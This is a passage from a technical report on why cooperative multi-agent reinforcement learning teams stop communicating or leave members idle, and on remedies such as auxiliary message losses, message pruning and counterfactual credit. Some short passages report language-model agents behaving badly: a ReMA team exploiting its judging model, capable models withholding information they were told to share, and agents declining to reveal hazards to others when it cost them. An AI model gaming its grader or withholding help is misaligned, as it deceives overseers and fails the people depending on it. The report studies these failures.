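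The listeners used the messages. When the experimenters replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol associated with one tunnel, the collector in a typical run reached that tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101.

Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not work. None of the 50 digit-sum runs with that reward was good. With a fixed listener, the most influential message need not depend on what the speaker observes, so the reward does not encourage the speaker to vary its messages with the situation.

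### What the two losses leave open

Neither loss depends on whether the information is useful. A speaker can satisfy the signalling loss by reporting the colour of the floor, and a listener can satisfy the listening loss by turning left after one symbol and right after another, whatever they mean. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point about mutual-information objectives that a misleading message can strongly change what the listener does and still lower the return. Eccles and colleagues intended their losses only to get the agents using the channel, after which the reward could improve the code.

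When robots act through velocity commands, even a high listening score may not mean that messages change their routes. The navigator in *Latent Telepathy* reacted to its message by 2.69 standard deviations but never changed its route. If those are standard deviations of the policy's own noise, and the two messages are equally common, this reaction would already give about 82% of the maximum listening score. The listening loss would be better suited to a policy that chooses between routes.

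Later results are mixed. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* that the two losses helped on three tasks, but a lot on only one, and needed a good deal of tuning for each task. In 2026, Chauhan and Bera tried the losses on the drone and ground vehicle. The vehicle succeeded in 93.1% of episodes with the losses and 98.3% with the plain learned channel, a difference of 5.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 4.0.

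We can learn little about collapsed teams from that comparison, because every method in it learned to communicate. The extra losses had no failure to fix and could only interfere with learning. The robot arms would have been a better test, because the plain channel did no better there than no communication. Chauhan and Bera do not report testing the signalling and listening losses on that task, so it is unclear whether those losses would have helped.

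It is also unclear how long to keep the losses on. A reasonable approach is to lower their weights once shuffling the messages clearly hurts the score, then check that shuffling still hurts it.

### Messages that describe what the speaker sees

The signalling loss asks only that messages differ between situations. Lin and colleagues gave the speaker a more specific job. Each agent turns its camera image into a list of features $\phi$, compresses the features into a message, and trains a decoder to recover them from the message alone. The speaker minimises the reconstruction error

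$$\lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the decoder's output. A network trained in this way is called an autoencoder. The reward trains the listener but not the message, so the speaker produces informative messages without any help from the listener.

They compared this with three alternatives over ten seeds. In the photograph game, each of two agents must name the class of the picture the other sees. In the door task, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the goal task, three agents search a grid, and fewer steps are better.

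| Messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with the signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The door result doesn't show that the team needed to talk, although it looks the most impressive. Lin and colleagues point out that one agent could open both doors by itself, so a scripted team might score close to 1 without messages. The silent team had evidently collapsed, and the autoencoder got the team out of that collapse, which is useful in itself. The photograph game has no such way to succeed without messages, and there the grounded agents did much better than the others but still made many mistakes.

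The main objection is that a useful message need not describe the observation. Suppose robot 1 in the corridor sees which pad is live, coded as $-1$ or $+1$, and how bright the room is, coded as $-3$ or $+3$. All four combinations are equally likely, and the robot can send one bit. The remaining squared error is 1 if the bit gives the brightness and 9 if it gives the live pad. The autoencoder therefore learns to report the brightness, and robot 2 gets no information about where to go. A second bit would solve the problem, because the message could then give both.

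Chauhan and Bera prove that the best message carries only what affects the listener's choice, which supports this objection. In their small worked example, a code that reconstructs the observation lost value and needed roughly twice the bits to recover it. They also tested an autoencoder on the drone task, where it scored 93.1%, the same as the signalling and listening losses.

Trained teams may carry useless information too. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) took teams trained on a StarCraft battle and set random parts of the listener's summary of its messages to zero. Some of the masked teams played better than the intact ones. With many random masks and only a few episodes for each, some would do better by chance, so this is suggestive at most.

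Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when agents have to be selective about what they send. It seems a good choice when the channel is wide compared with what the speaker sees, but a poor one when, for example, the speaker sees a camera image and can send only two bits.

### Contrastive messages

A contrastive loss needs no decoder. It pulls related messages together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, treat the messages of different agents as partial views of the same scene. For a message $m$, let $P$ be the messages that any agent sent within five steps of it in the same episode, and let $K$ be all the other messages in a batch of episodes. The loss is

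$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} \log \frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k \in K} \exp(m\cdot k/\eta)}$$

Messages are vectors of length 1, so $m\cdot h$ measures how similar two of them are. The constant $\eta$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from good matches. As with the autoencoder, the reward trains the rest of the policy but not the message.

On three grid tasks with six seeds each, contrastive training did better than the autoencoder, the listening loss and DIAL, which passes gradients from listener to speaker. The gain was largest in the task where three agents had to find a goal and each saw only a 3 × 3 patch. In that task, a classifier could identify which of five regions held the goal from 91% of the contrastive messages, compared with 76% for the autoencoder and 68% for DIAL. Different agents also sent more similar messages when shown the same observation,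 so a listener had in effect one code to learn instead of several.

The method did poorly in the predator-prey task with a window of one step. But a wide window also has a drawback, because the loss rewards whatever stays the same over several steps, and a message such as "stop now" changes too fast to be rewarded.

In the tasks in this report where only the speaker knows the hidden fact, the listener's messages can't contain it. Including the fact therefore helps the speaker's messages resemble each other over time, but doesn't make them any more like the listener's. Contrastive learning should therefore work best when the agents' views overlap. This is an inference from the formula, and Lo and colleagues expect the loss to work in general even when views don't overlap.

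### Slowly updated targets

A contrastive loss compares the encoder's messages with other messages that the same encoder produced, and all of them shift at every update. In May 2026, Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026), in *SCALE-COMM*, addressed this with a second, slower copy of the encoder. Only the ordinary encoder, with parameters $\theta$, learns by gradient descent. The copy's parameters $\bar\theta$ follow by averaging:

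$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \mu\bar\theta + (1-\mu)\theta$$

With $\mu = 0.99$, for example, the copy takes 69 updates to reflect half of a sudden change in the encoder. The loss compares new messages with the copy's output, so the reference changes slowly even if the encoder changes suddenly. Slow target networks serve the same purpose in value learning. The method also stores past encodings for comparison, trains messages to predict later ones, and groups messages around a small set of prototypes.

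Over five seeds, agents using the new method took about 120 steps to find the goal, compared with 175 for Lo and colleagues' method and 215 for the autoencoder. In a simulated warehouse, three robots made 37.2 deliveries per episode with the new method. With three standard methods from image recognition, they made 35.1 to 35.3, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 2.8, so the practical gain there is small. Training with the new method took about 77% longer than with lighter methods.

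In the ablations, removing contrastive alignment lowered the accuracy of matching encodings to their tasks from 98.4% to 71.2%, and removing prototypes lowered the agreement between groups of messages and true task categories from 0.873 to 0.392. Abouelyazid and Hammad report how these changes affected the quality of the encodings, but not how they affected deliveries. The averaging is a sensible idea, but none of the ablations removes the slow copy, so the study doesn't test it separately.

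A more basic problem for reviving a dead channel is that the agents, as the paper describes them, don't explicitly pass messages to each other while they act. Each robot decides using its own encoding and its own list of candidate deliveries, so the gains may come from better perception rather than communication.

Training the encoder first on episodes from a hand-written policy is still worth copying, because the robots in those episodes already move. When a team stands still, its observations are almost identical at every step, so an encoder can't learn much from them, whether it is trained as an autoencoder or with a contrastive loss.

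Another current approach, from *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026), ties messages to actions. A predictor tries to infer each agent's action from its message, and training raises the mutual information between the two. The method beat versions with and without communication on three benchmarks. It should suit robot 1 in the corridor, whose walk reveals the live pad, but not a stationary scout, which does nothing worth reporting. High mutual information also doesn't prove that other agents use the messages, because Lowe and colleagues' agents sent messages that matched their own actions even when no other agent could read them.

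### Gradients through the channel

In simulation, the listener's error can also train the speaker directly, as in DIAL. This requires a differentiable channel and a way to pass gradients between agents during training, so it is more natural to try when one program trains the whole team than when robots learn separately.

Evidence since DIAL's early successes doesn't favour it as a remedy on its own. Villanger and Bojesen tested it in 2023 on their sequence-guessing game. They also adapted the signalling loss to real-valued messages, whose entropy is hard to estimate, by pushing two messages apart whenever they are closer than a set distance. The table gives the score of the best batch in each run, averaged over 30 runs, where the maximum is 1.

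| How the speaker learns | Without gradients from the listener | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| Signalling loss | 0.803 | 0.958 |
| Both | 0.897 | 0.921 |

Gradients helped a lot when the speaker had the signalling loss, but not when it learned from reward. Plausibly, the signalling loss keeps the messages distinct while the gradients make them relevant. With discrete symbols, which were tested only without gradients, the signalling loss alone scored 0.551, reward alone 0.693, and the two together 0.782.

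Gradients combine less well with messages that already have their own training objective. When Lo and colleagues added gradients to the contrastive loss and to the autoencoder, performance generally fell, though it stayed about the same in the goal task. Lin and colleagues had seen much the same when they used the reward to train the autoencoder's messages. Abouelyazid and Hammad's results partly conflict with these, since gradients cut the contrastive method's time in their goal task from 175 steps to 140. The safest course is to run the method with and without gradients on a few seeds.

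### When messages carry a charge

Real radios have limited bandwidth and power, so designers often subtract a small penalty from the reward for each message. This can shut down a channel before it becomes useful. While messages don't yet mean anything, sending them brings no benefit, so even a penalty of 0.01 per message makes silence the better policy. This is the stillness condition applied to messages instead of movement. It holds in the corridor even though a working code would raise the average return from 0.35 to 0.8.

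Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a typical failure. Their agents have a gate that decides at each step whether to send, and training maximises the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the number of messages. They added two stabilisers:

- **Alternating episodes.** Half the episodes carry the charge and half don't, and a flag in the observation tells the agents which kind they are in. The agents can leave the gate open in the free episodes and learn what to say there. Without the flag they would have to treat all episodes alike, and would face half the charge everywhere.
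- **Message forwarding.** If no new message arrives, the listener receives the last one again, so it doesn't have to remember it.

Alternating episodes helped consistently in a task where one of five agents observes which of 20 actions is rewarded. With one combination of network and gate, the channel switched off without them. Forwarding had less consistent effects. In a predator-prey task, TarMAC, which uses attention to weigh incoming messages, failed to train without forwarding, while CommNet, which averages the messages, did better without it.

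In that task, ten agents had to gather on one prey in a 20 × 20 grid. Agents without a channel succeeded in 14% of episodes. The table shows results for gates trained with gradients. An agent that messages all nine teammates at every step sends 711 messages per episode.

| Charge per message | TarMAC: messages | TarMAC: success | CommNet: messages | CommNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 711 | 81% | 711 | 79% |
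| 0.001 | 182 | 83% | 89 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 21% | 25 | 59% |

With TarMAC, the small message penalty removed three quarters of the messages without hurting performance, which is the paper's main result. A penalty ten times larger reduced the team's performance most of the way to that of agents that can't communicate, despite the stabilisers. CommNet's performance fell a lot under both penalties, though slightly less under the larger one. The right penalty evidently depends on the network, and a designer has to search for it.

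The task with the secret action shows the same range. The best version sent 6.5 messages per episode instead of 76, and the listeners' return fell only from 17.9 to 17.1 out of 20. The worst version sent 1.8, and the return fell to 4.6. One broadcast to four teammates counts as four messages, so in the worst version the agent that knew the secret must have sent nothing in more than half of the episodes.

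A learned gate should also beat one that opens at random about as often. In a navigation task where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, Vijay and colleagues' learned gate was open 29% of the time and episodes took 16.4 steps, compared with 22.2 steps for a random gate open 30% of the time. Agents that always communicated took only 14.8 steps, so sending fewer messages did make episodes longer in this task.

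### Talking freely first

Zuo and colleagues take the alternation idea further. In July 2026 they argued that agents should first learn to cooperate with free messages, and only then learn which ones to drop. For each message, they compare the team's estimated value when the message arrives with the value when it doesn't and the listeners choose again:

$$\Delta Q = Q(\text{actions with the message}) - Q(\text{actions without it})$$

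A small network learns to predict this difference. Training then shrinks the messages with low predicted value, while a second term keeps the team from forgetting how to cooperate by penalising each agent for moving away from the action values it had before pruning began. The method removed 80–90% of the traffic in most tasks, with performance comparable to the best existing methods.

When two messages carry the same information, each looks worthless while the other is present, but dropping both would lose that information. Zuo and colleagues show that their combined objective favours keeping one of them.

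Vijay and colleagues objected to two-phase training because messages learned in the first phase can't adapt to the gate learned in the second. This is a fair criticism of methods that freeze the messages, but it applies less to this one, which keeps adjusting both the messages and the policy during pruning.

Pruning can't help a team that has never learned to use its channel, because all of its messages would have a value close to zero and pruning would remove them. The shuffling test should therefore come before pruning.

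### Choosing a remedy

If the designer knows which fact the listener lacks and can write a code for it, an engineered message is the simplest choice, and in the arms task it was also the best. If the final code has to be learned, the scripted speaker can still train the listener first. The auxiliary losses are for tasks where nobody can write the code in advance. Of these, the signalling and listening losses are a sensible place to start because they require the fewest assumptions about what the message should contain.

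| Remedy | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered messages | Knowing the hidden fact and a code for it | The code leaves out something the listener needs |
| Trained listener first | A scripted speaker for the first phase, and a longer training run | Some seeds still fail to find a code |
| Signalling and listening losses | Discrete messages, or a version for real numbers; tuning for each task | Messages that are informative about the wrong thing |
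| Autoencoder | A decoder during training, and a channel wide enough for the observation | Bits spent on irrelevant detail |
| Contrastive loss | Messages from many varied episodes, and preferably overlapping views | Loss of facts that change quickly or that only one agent sees |
| Gradients through the channel | A differentiable channel, and a link for gradients during training | Conflict with other losses on the message |
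| Free messages first, then pruning | A team that already communicates | Removal of every message if the channel was never in use |

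## When one agent works and its teammates go idle

A team can earn a respectable return while one of its members does nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls this the lazy agent problem. It starts when one agent learns a useful policy before the others. A teammate's exploration then mostly hinders that agent and lowers the shared reward, so the teammate learns to keep still.

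Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. Suppose the better player scores from 30% of its shots and the worse one from 10%. Each time the worse player shoots instead of the better one, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The worse player learns not to shoot, so it never gets the practice it needs. The problem isn't limited to agents that learn separately, as Sunehag and colleagues also saw it when a single network controlled both.

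### When idling is the best reply

In a made-up example, two warehouse robots share a narrow aisle with one passing place. The table gives the number of crates they deliver per episode, which is also the team's reward.

| | Robot 2 stays parked | Robot 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 drives straight through | 10 | 8 |
| Robot 1 gives way | 9 | 16 |

Suppose robot 1 learns first, while robot 2 rarely leaves its parking spot. Robot 1 then does better by driving straight through than by giving way. Once it does this every time, the team delivers two fewer crates if robot 2 works, so robot 2's best reply is to stay parked. Neither robot can improve the score alone, so the team stays at 10 crates, although the two could deliver 16 together. Working raises the score only if robot 1 gives way more than 2/9 of the time, and giving way raises it only if robot 2 works more than 1/9 of the time.

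The predators that stopped hunting were stuck in a similar way, but their near-zero return made the failure visible. Here one robot has a job it can do alone, so the score looks good even if its teammates do nothing.

### Rewards that carry the teammates' luck

A shared reward also varies for reasons unrelated to the agent learning from it. Suppose a robot would add 0.2 crates per episode by working, while each teammate's deliveries vary with a standard deviation of 1. To detect the improvement at two standard errors, the robot needs about 200 episodes each of working and idling if it has one teammate, 1,800 if it has nine and 19,800 if it has 99. Subtracting the average reward doesn't help, because the variation around the average remains.

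This noise doesn't favour idleness over any other useless behaviour. If a robot happens to be spinning when a teammate delivers a crate, the update makes spinning more likely. Noise is therefore a better explanation for an agent that never became useful than for one that learned to keep out of the way.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned without the agent. Amato describes the version that removes the agent altogether. In another version, the agent's action $u_i$ is replaced by a default action $d_i$, such as standing still, while the teammates' actions $u_{-i}$ stay the same:

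$$D_i = r(s,u) - r(s,(u_{-i},d_i))$$

If the team's reward is the sum of separate deliveries, the teammates' deliveries cancel and $D_i$ contains only the agent's own. The number of episodes the agent needs then no longer grows with the size of the team.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal, 2026) studies a related problem, in which several language models produce answers and a router picks one. In a pre-registered experiment, nine agents learned faster from a signal based on each agent's contribution than from the shared reward ($p = 7.5 \times 10^{-5}$), and they tolerated twice the learning rate. Ben-Gal also proved that such signals leave the system's gradient unchanged, so they can help only by lowering noise.

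Difference rewards therefore don't remove a bad equilibrium. If robot 1 drives straight through, robot 2's difference reward is $8 - 10 = -2$ for working and 0 for staying parked. Robot 2 still learns to stay parked, perhaps faster than before.

Difference rewards also have practical problems. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that they usually need extra simulations for every agent, and that it is often unclear which default action to use. The comparison with the default action is also sound only within a single step, because a robot's earlier moves affect the state $s$ in which the next comparison takes place. If the default is standing still, a robot that keeps driving into a doorway and out again might earn credit each time it leaves, because standing still would have blocked the doorway.

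### A counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues' own method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), replaces the extra simulations with a critic that sees the whole team. The critic estimates the value of the joint action and subtracts the average value over the agent's alternatives, weighted by how often its policy chooses them:

$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i'|h_i)\,Q(s,(u_{-i},u_i'))$$

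If robot 2 works 10% of the time while robot 1 drives straight through, the baseline is 9.8, so the advantage is −1.8 for working and 0.2 for staying parked.

The experiment used battles in the video game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Each agent saw only as far as its unit could shoot, and all the agents shared one reward based on damage, kills and victory. The table compares the percentage of battles won over 35 training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. The middle column shows results for the same kind of critic without the counterfactual baseline.

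| Units per side | Hand-written script | Ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 83 ± 5 | 87 ± 3 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 71 ± 9 | 81 ± 5 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 76 ± 1 | 82 ± 3 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 39 ± 5 | 47 ± 5 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points to the win rate, although with three marines the gain could be chance. In the mixed battle, COMA did worse than a script that runs forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time. Win rates don't show whether any units were idle.

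COMA's learning signal shrinks as a policy becomes more certain. Foerster and colleagues credit this for COMA's stable training, but it is a drawback for an agent that is already idle. If robot 2 stays parked 99.9% of the time, the baseline almost equals the value of staying parked, so nearly all the robot's updates are close to zero. The critic also has very little data on what happens when robot 2 works.

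### Splitting the value into a sum

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method Sunehag and colleagues proposed, are a form of value factorisation in which $Q_{tot}$ is simply the sum of one value per agent:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each agent's part depends only on its own history, so it can account only for rewards that the agent's own observations help predict. If a robot sees itself approaching the drop-off point, its part rises before the delivery, while a teammate elsewhere observes nothing that would predict the delivery.

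Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent and centralised learners on seven two-player grid tasks, using ten seeds and 50,000 episodes per run. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back, and the best plan was for one agent to pick up while the other returned. VDN did much better than the alternatives overall, but when both agents had to use a single corridor, one still became lazy unless they shared a network.

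Sharing a network probably helps because whatever one agent learns, the other can do too, so neither stays the worse player for long. With a shared network and an identifier for each agent, the team learned the task perfectly. But sharing caused problems in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

VDN doesn't remove the warehouse equilibrium either. If robot 1 always drives straight through, the best-fitting sum values robot 2's work at 2 less than staying parked. (Value factorisation has other suboptimal stable points, as the predators showed.)

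### Rewards for causing the result

To make an idle agent work, the reward has to depend on what that agent did. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, multiply the team's reward by a factor $c_i$, which is 1 if the agent helped to cause the reward and 0 otherwise. The Q-learning target becomes

$$c_i\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(h_i',a')$$

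With a perfect test of causation, robot 2 would receive 8 for working and nothing for staying parked. It would start working even though the team's score would fall at first, and robot 1 could then raise the score to 16 by learning to give way. But the same rule would make robot 2 work even if the aisle had no passing place and the robot could help most by staying out of the aisle.

Pina and colleagues tested causal rewards in StarCraft battles with five marines per side, where the environment gave few rewards. Under ordinary independent Q-learning, only two of the five learned to shoot. The others roamed around, so a check for standing still would have missed them. With causal rewards, all five contributed.

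Deciding which agent caused a reward is the hard part. In the predator-prey task, a hand-written rule gives a predator credit for a capture if a prey was in its field of view one step earlier. The rule therefore gives full credit to a predator that only watches, and none to one that drove the prey towards its teammates from out of sight. As written, it also cancels the penalty for each time step, because it gives credit only when the reward is positive. A neural network that infers the causes matched the hand-written rules 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. Most of its errors gave credit where the rule gave none, which is less harmful because the agent then receives the shared reward.

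### When agents care only about their own rewards

A seemingly simpler alternative is to reward each agent for its own results. If robot 2 can deliver three of the eight crates in the warehouse, its reward would be 3 for working and 0 for staying parked, so the robot would work.

Sunehag and colleagues' Checkers task shows how individual rewards can remove the incentive to cooperate. The team gains 10 when the first agent eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. For the second agent, the gain and loss are only 1. Lemons block the way to the apples. If the second agent eats a lemon to clear the way and leaves the apple behind it to the first, the team gains 9 overall. With individual rewards, the second agent would lose 1 for the lemon and receive nothing for its teammate's apple, so it would do better to eat the apple itself or stay away.

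Language-model teams show a milder version of this. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) trained a team of writers and reviewers, then replaced the joint reward with local ones. On 150 writing prompts, the score for structure and style fell from 98.7% to 94.0%, and the average exchange grew from 8.3 to 12.1 turns. Ben-Gal gives a formal explanation for one kind of local reward, in which only the agent whose answer the router selects is rewarded. Each agent then learns to win selection, even when this takes reward away from a better teammate.

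### When each agent pays for its own effort

Idleness can also be individually rational if agents share the benefits of work but each bears the cost of its own. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies a classic economic condition. Suppose effort costs an agent $\kappa$, adds $\Delta Y$ to the team's output and earns the agent a share $\alpha$ of that. The effort is worthwhile for the team but not for the agent when

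$$\alpha\,\Delta Y < \kappa < \Delta Y$$

If four robots share a reward of 1 equally for each delivery, and the robot making the delivery incurs an effort penalty of 0.3, each delivery raises the team's total return by 0.7 but lowers the delivering robot's own return by 0.05.

Malenfant tested this with language models that could either collect a small reward or give up reward to reveal a hazard facing another agent. Scripted partners made the effect of each choice certain. GPT-5.6 Sol never revealed the hazard just below the calculated break-even share and always revealed it just above. Fable 5 revealed it in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so was a private loss. Because Malenfant did not train the models, the experiment shows that some models respond to the incentive but does not show that training on a shared reward produces idleness.

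Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that independent PPO consistently learned to free-ride in their benchmarks, where an agent's effort reduced its own reward. They make each agent plan for its partner doing worse than usual, using the risk-seeking objective described earlier but with a negative $\lambda$. Suppose either of two robots can clear a doorway, which lowers its own reward by 0.3, and both earn 1 if the doorway gets cleared. If the partner clears it 95% of the time, relying on the partner earns 0.95 on average and clearing it earns 0.7. With $\lambda$ below about −3.8, relying on the partner is worth less than 0.7 under the new objective, so the robot clears the doorway itself.

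Qu and colleagues proved that enough risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding in symmetric two-player games, and they report that it eliminated free-riding in their experiments. Risk aversion has no effect if the partner always clears the doorway, because the agent then faces no risk. They therefore also use an entropy bonus to keep the partner's behaviour partly random. Risk aversion would be the wrong remedy for the predators, since an agent that expects its partner to fail has even less reason to attempt a joint capture.

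### A reasoning team in which one model stopped reasoning

Teams of language models trained by reinforcement learning can develop the same fault. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems with two agents. A planner breaks the problem into steps and a reasoner carries them out. The agents take turns and share one network but have different instructions.

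During training, the reasoner increasingly returned blanks or copied the planner. In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the repeated E and calculated 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank, and the team answered 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260.

To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one step of the dialogue and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but during training the reasoner's dropped almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on a test of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%.

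They trace the problem partly to the training objective. ReMA samples a group of dialogues per problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a dialogue has $n$ turns and turn $t$ on its own would change the network by $g_t$, the dialogue's contribution to the update is

$$\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Each turn of a successful two-turn dialogue counts three times as much as a turn of a successful six-turn one. Early in training, dialogues with blank or copied replies were shorter, so the successful ones among them got extra reinforcement.

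This explanation is incomplete because the same formula also gives short failures a larger penalty per turn, although Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are penalised less. If short and long dialogues succeed equally often, the two effects roughly cancel. Dividing by $n$ can amplify an early advantage of short dialogues, but it doesn't create one.

Their remedy removes this division and adds a reward for influence, averaged over similar steps in different dialogues. The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward steps that made the next step less likely, so anyone reimplementing it should check the sign. They also train the reasoner to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

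| Model size (parameters) | One model trained alone | ReMA | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The first column matters most because the original team did worse than a single model at every size. The remedy reversed that, though the restarts required extra supervised training on examples prepared with GPT-4o. In ablations on the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9% when the division was restored and to 45.3% when the influence reward was removed. Removing the restarts lowered it only to 50.6%.

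Training collapsed after about 30 steps when each turn was rewarded with a score from a separate judging model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agents exploiting the judge.

### Do language-model teams need individual credit?

Results from 2026 conflict on this. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a planner credit for the difference between the team's result and the solver's result alone. On the same kind of 500-problem test, this beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models they tried. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so no single gain is convincing. With a different optimiser, one model fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward. If the solver already gets the right answer alone, the planner's credit is at most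 zero whatever it writes, so it has little to learn from.

Two systems from November 2026 do without individual credit. *s³* (2026) runs eight independent teams on each problem and gives every member of team $g$ the same advantage:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Comparing the teams reinforces behaviour that distinguishes successful teams from failed ones. However, if the same member is idle in all eight teams, the comparison does not train it to behave differently.

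*Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains all its agents on a single collective advantage and lets them learn their roles. It cites earlier work in which independent PPO, with a shared network and only a team reward, matched the credit-assignment methods on StarCraft. Given that result and Amato's finding that centralised critics often add little, it makes sense to try the shared reward first and measure whether any agent is idle.

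The problem is still unsolved for larger teams. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey published in May, lists free-riding under a shared reward and routing most work to a single agent among the open problems. One proposed remedy is the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution over all the subteams it could join. With 100 agents there are about $10^{30}$ subteams, so any practical method has to approximate the value, and the survey leaves open whether approximation is feasible for teams of that size.

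### Lazy, or simply not needed?

An agent that barely moves may still be essential, as a goalkeeper is for most of a match. Replacing an idle teammate with a do-nothing policy, as suggested earlier, shows whether it contributes. For robots, removing the agent from the scene is also useful, because a parked robot may be blocking an aisle or holding a door open. These tests need enough episodes to include rare events. If a robot matters in one episode out of 50, a hundred test episodes will contain only about two such cases.

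An unchanged return shows that the agent contributes nothing at present, but not whether it could. Testing that requires replacing the agent with a competent script. In the warehouse, this test would at first suggest that idling was right, because the score falls from 10 to 8 when robot 2 works. The score rises to 16 only after robot 1 has retrained alongside the script.

| Return without the agent | Return with a scripted worker, after teammates retrain | Likely explanation |
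|---|---|---|
| Falls | Not needed for this question | The agent contributes, even if it seldom moves |
| Unchanged | Rises | Lazy agent |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The task doesn't need another worker |
| Rises | Rises | The agent gets in the way, but a better policy would help |

Removing one agent at a time can also mislead when two agents do the same job, because each looks dispensable while the other is there. Removing both at once shows whether the team needs at least one of them.

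Scripting can also distinguish language-model agents that won't help from those that can't. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) automated one side of the communication between agents and found that several capable models withheld information, even though they had been told to help and lost nothing by sharing it.

Finally, an agent may be unnecessary only under the training conditions. In Malenfant's game, optimising the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1 raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid to check for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompts relied on the option with the highest visible value always being the dangerous one, as it was in the training episodes. When Malenfant broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero. The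 removal test should therefore include conditions the team did not meet in training.

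## When a team that had learned to move stops: instability during training

In some runs the team's score rises for hours and then falls, unlike the steady score of a team with one idle member. Agents loaded from checkpoints saved before the fall still drive well. Either each agent's learning has disrupted the others' estimates, or the networks have become less able to learn.

### An environment that changes whenever a teammate learns

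Let $P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$ be the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and its teammates take $a_{-i}$. Agent $i$ controls only its own action, so what it experiences is an average over its teammates' current policies:

$$P_i^t(s'|s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}^t}\left[P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})\right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}^t$ is the teammates' policies at point $t$ in training. $P_i^t$ changes whenever a teammate's policy does, even though the physics in $P$ never changes.

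In the earlier example of two robots at a doorway, the team earns 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and -1 if both go. Suppose robot 2 used to go 10% of the time and now goes half the time.

| Robot 2's behaviour | Value of going for robot 1 | Value of waiting for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier: goes 10% of the time | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Now: goes 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stored experience, half from each period | 0.4 | 0.3 |

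Robot 1 should now wait. But Q-learners usually train on a replay buffer, a store of past steps, and the steps in it still make going look better than waiting. They are accurate records, but half of them date from before the partner changed its behaviour. Q-learning also estimates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next, so the error spreads backwards and the robot overvalues driving up to the doorway too.

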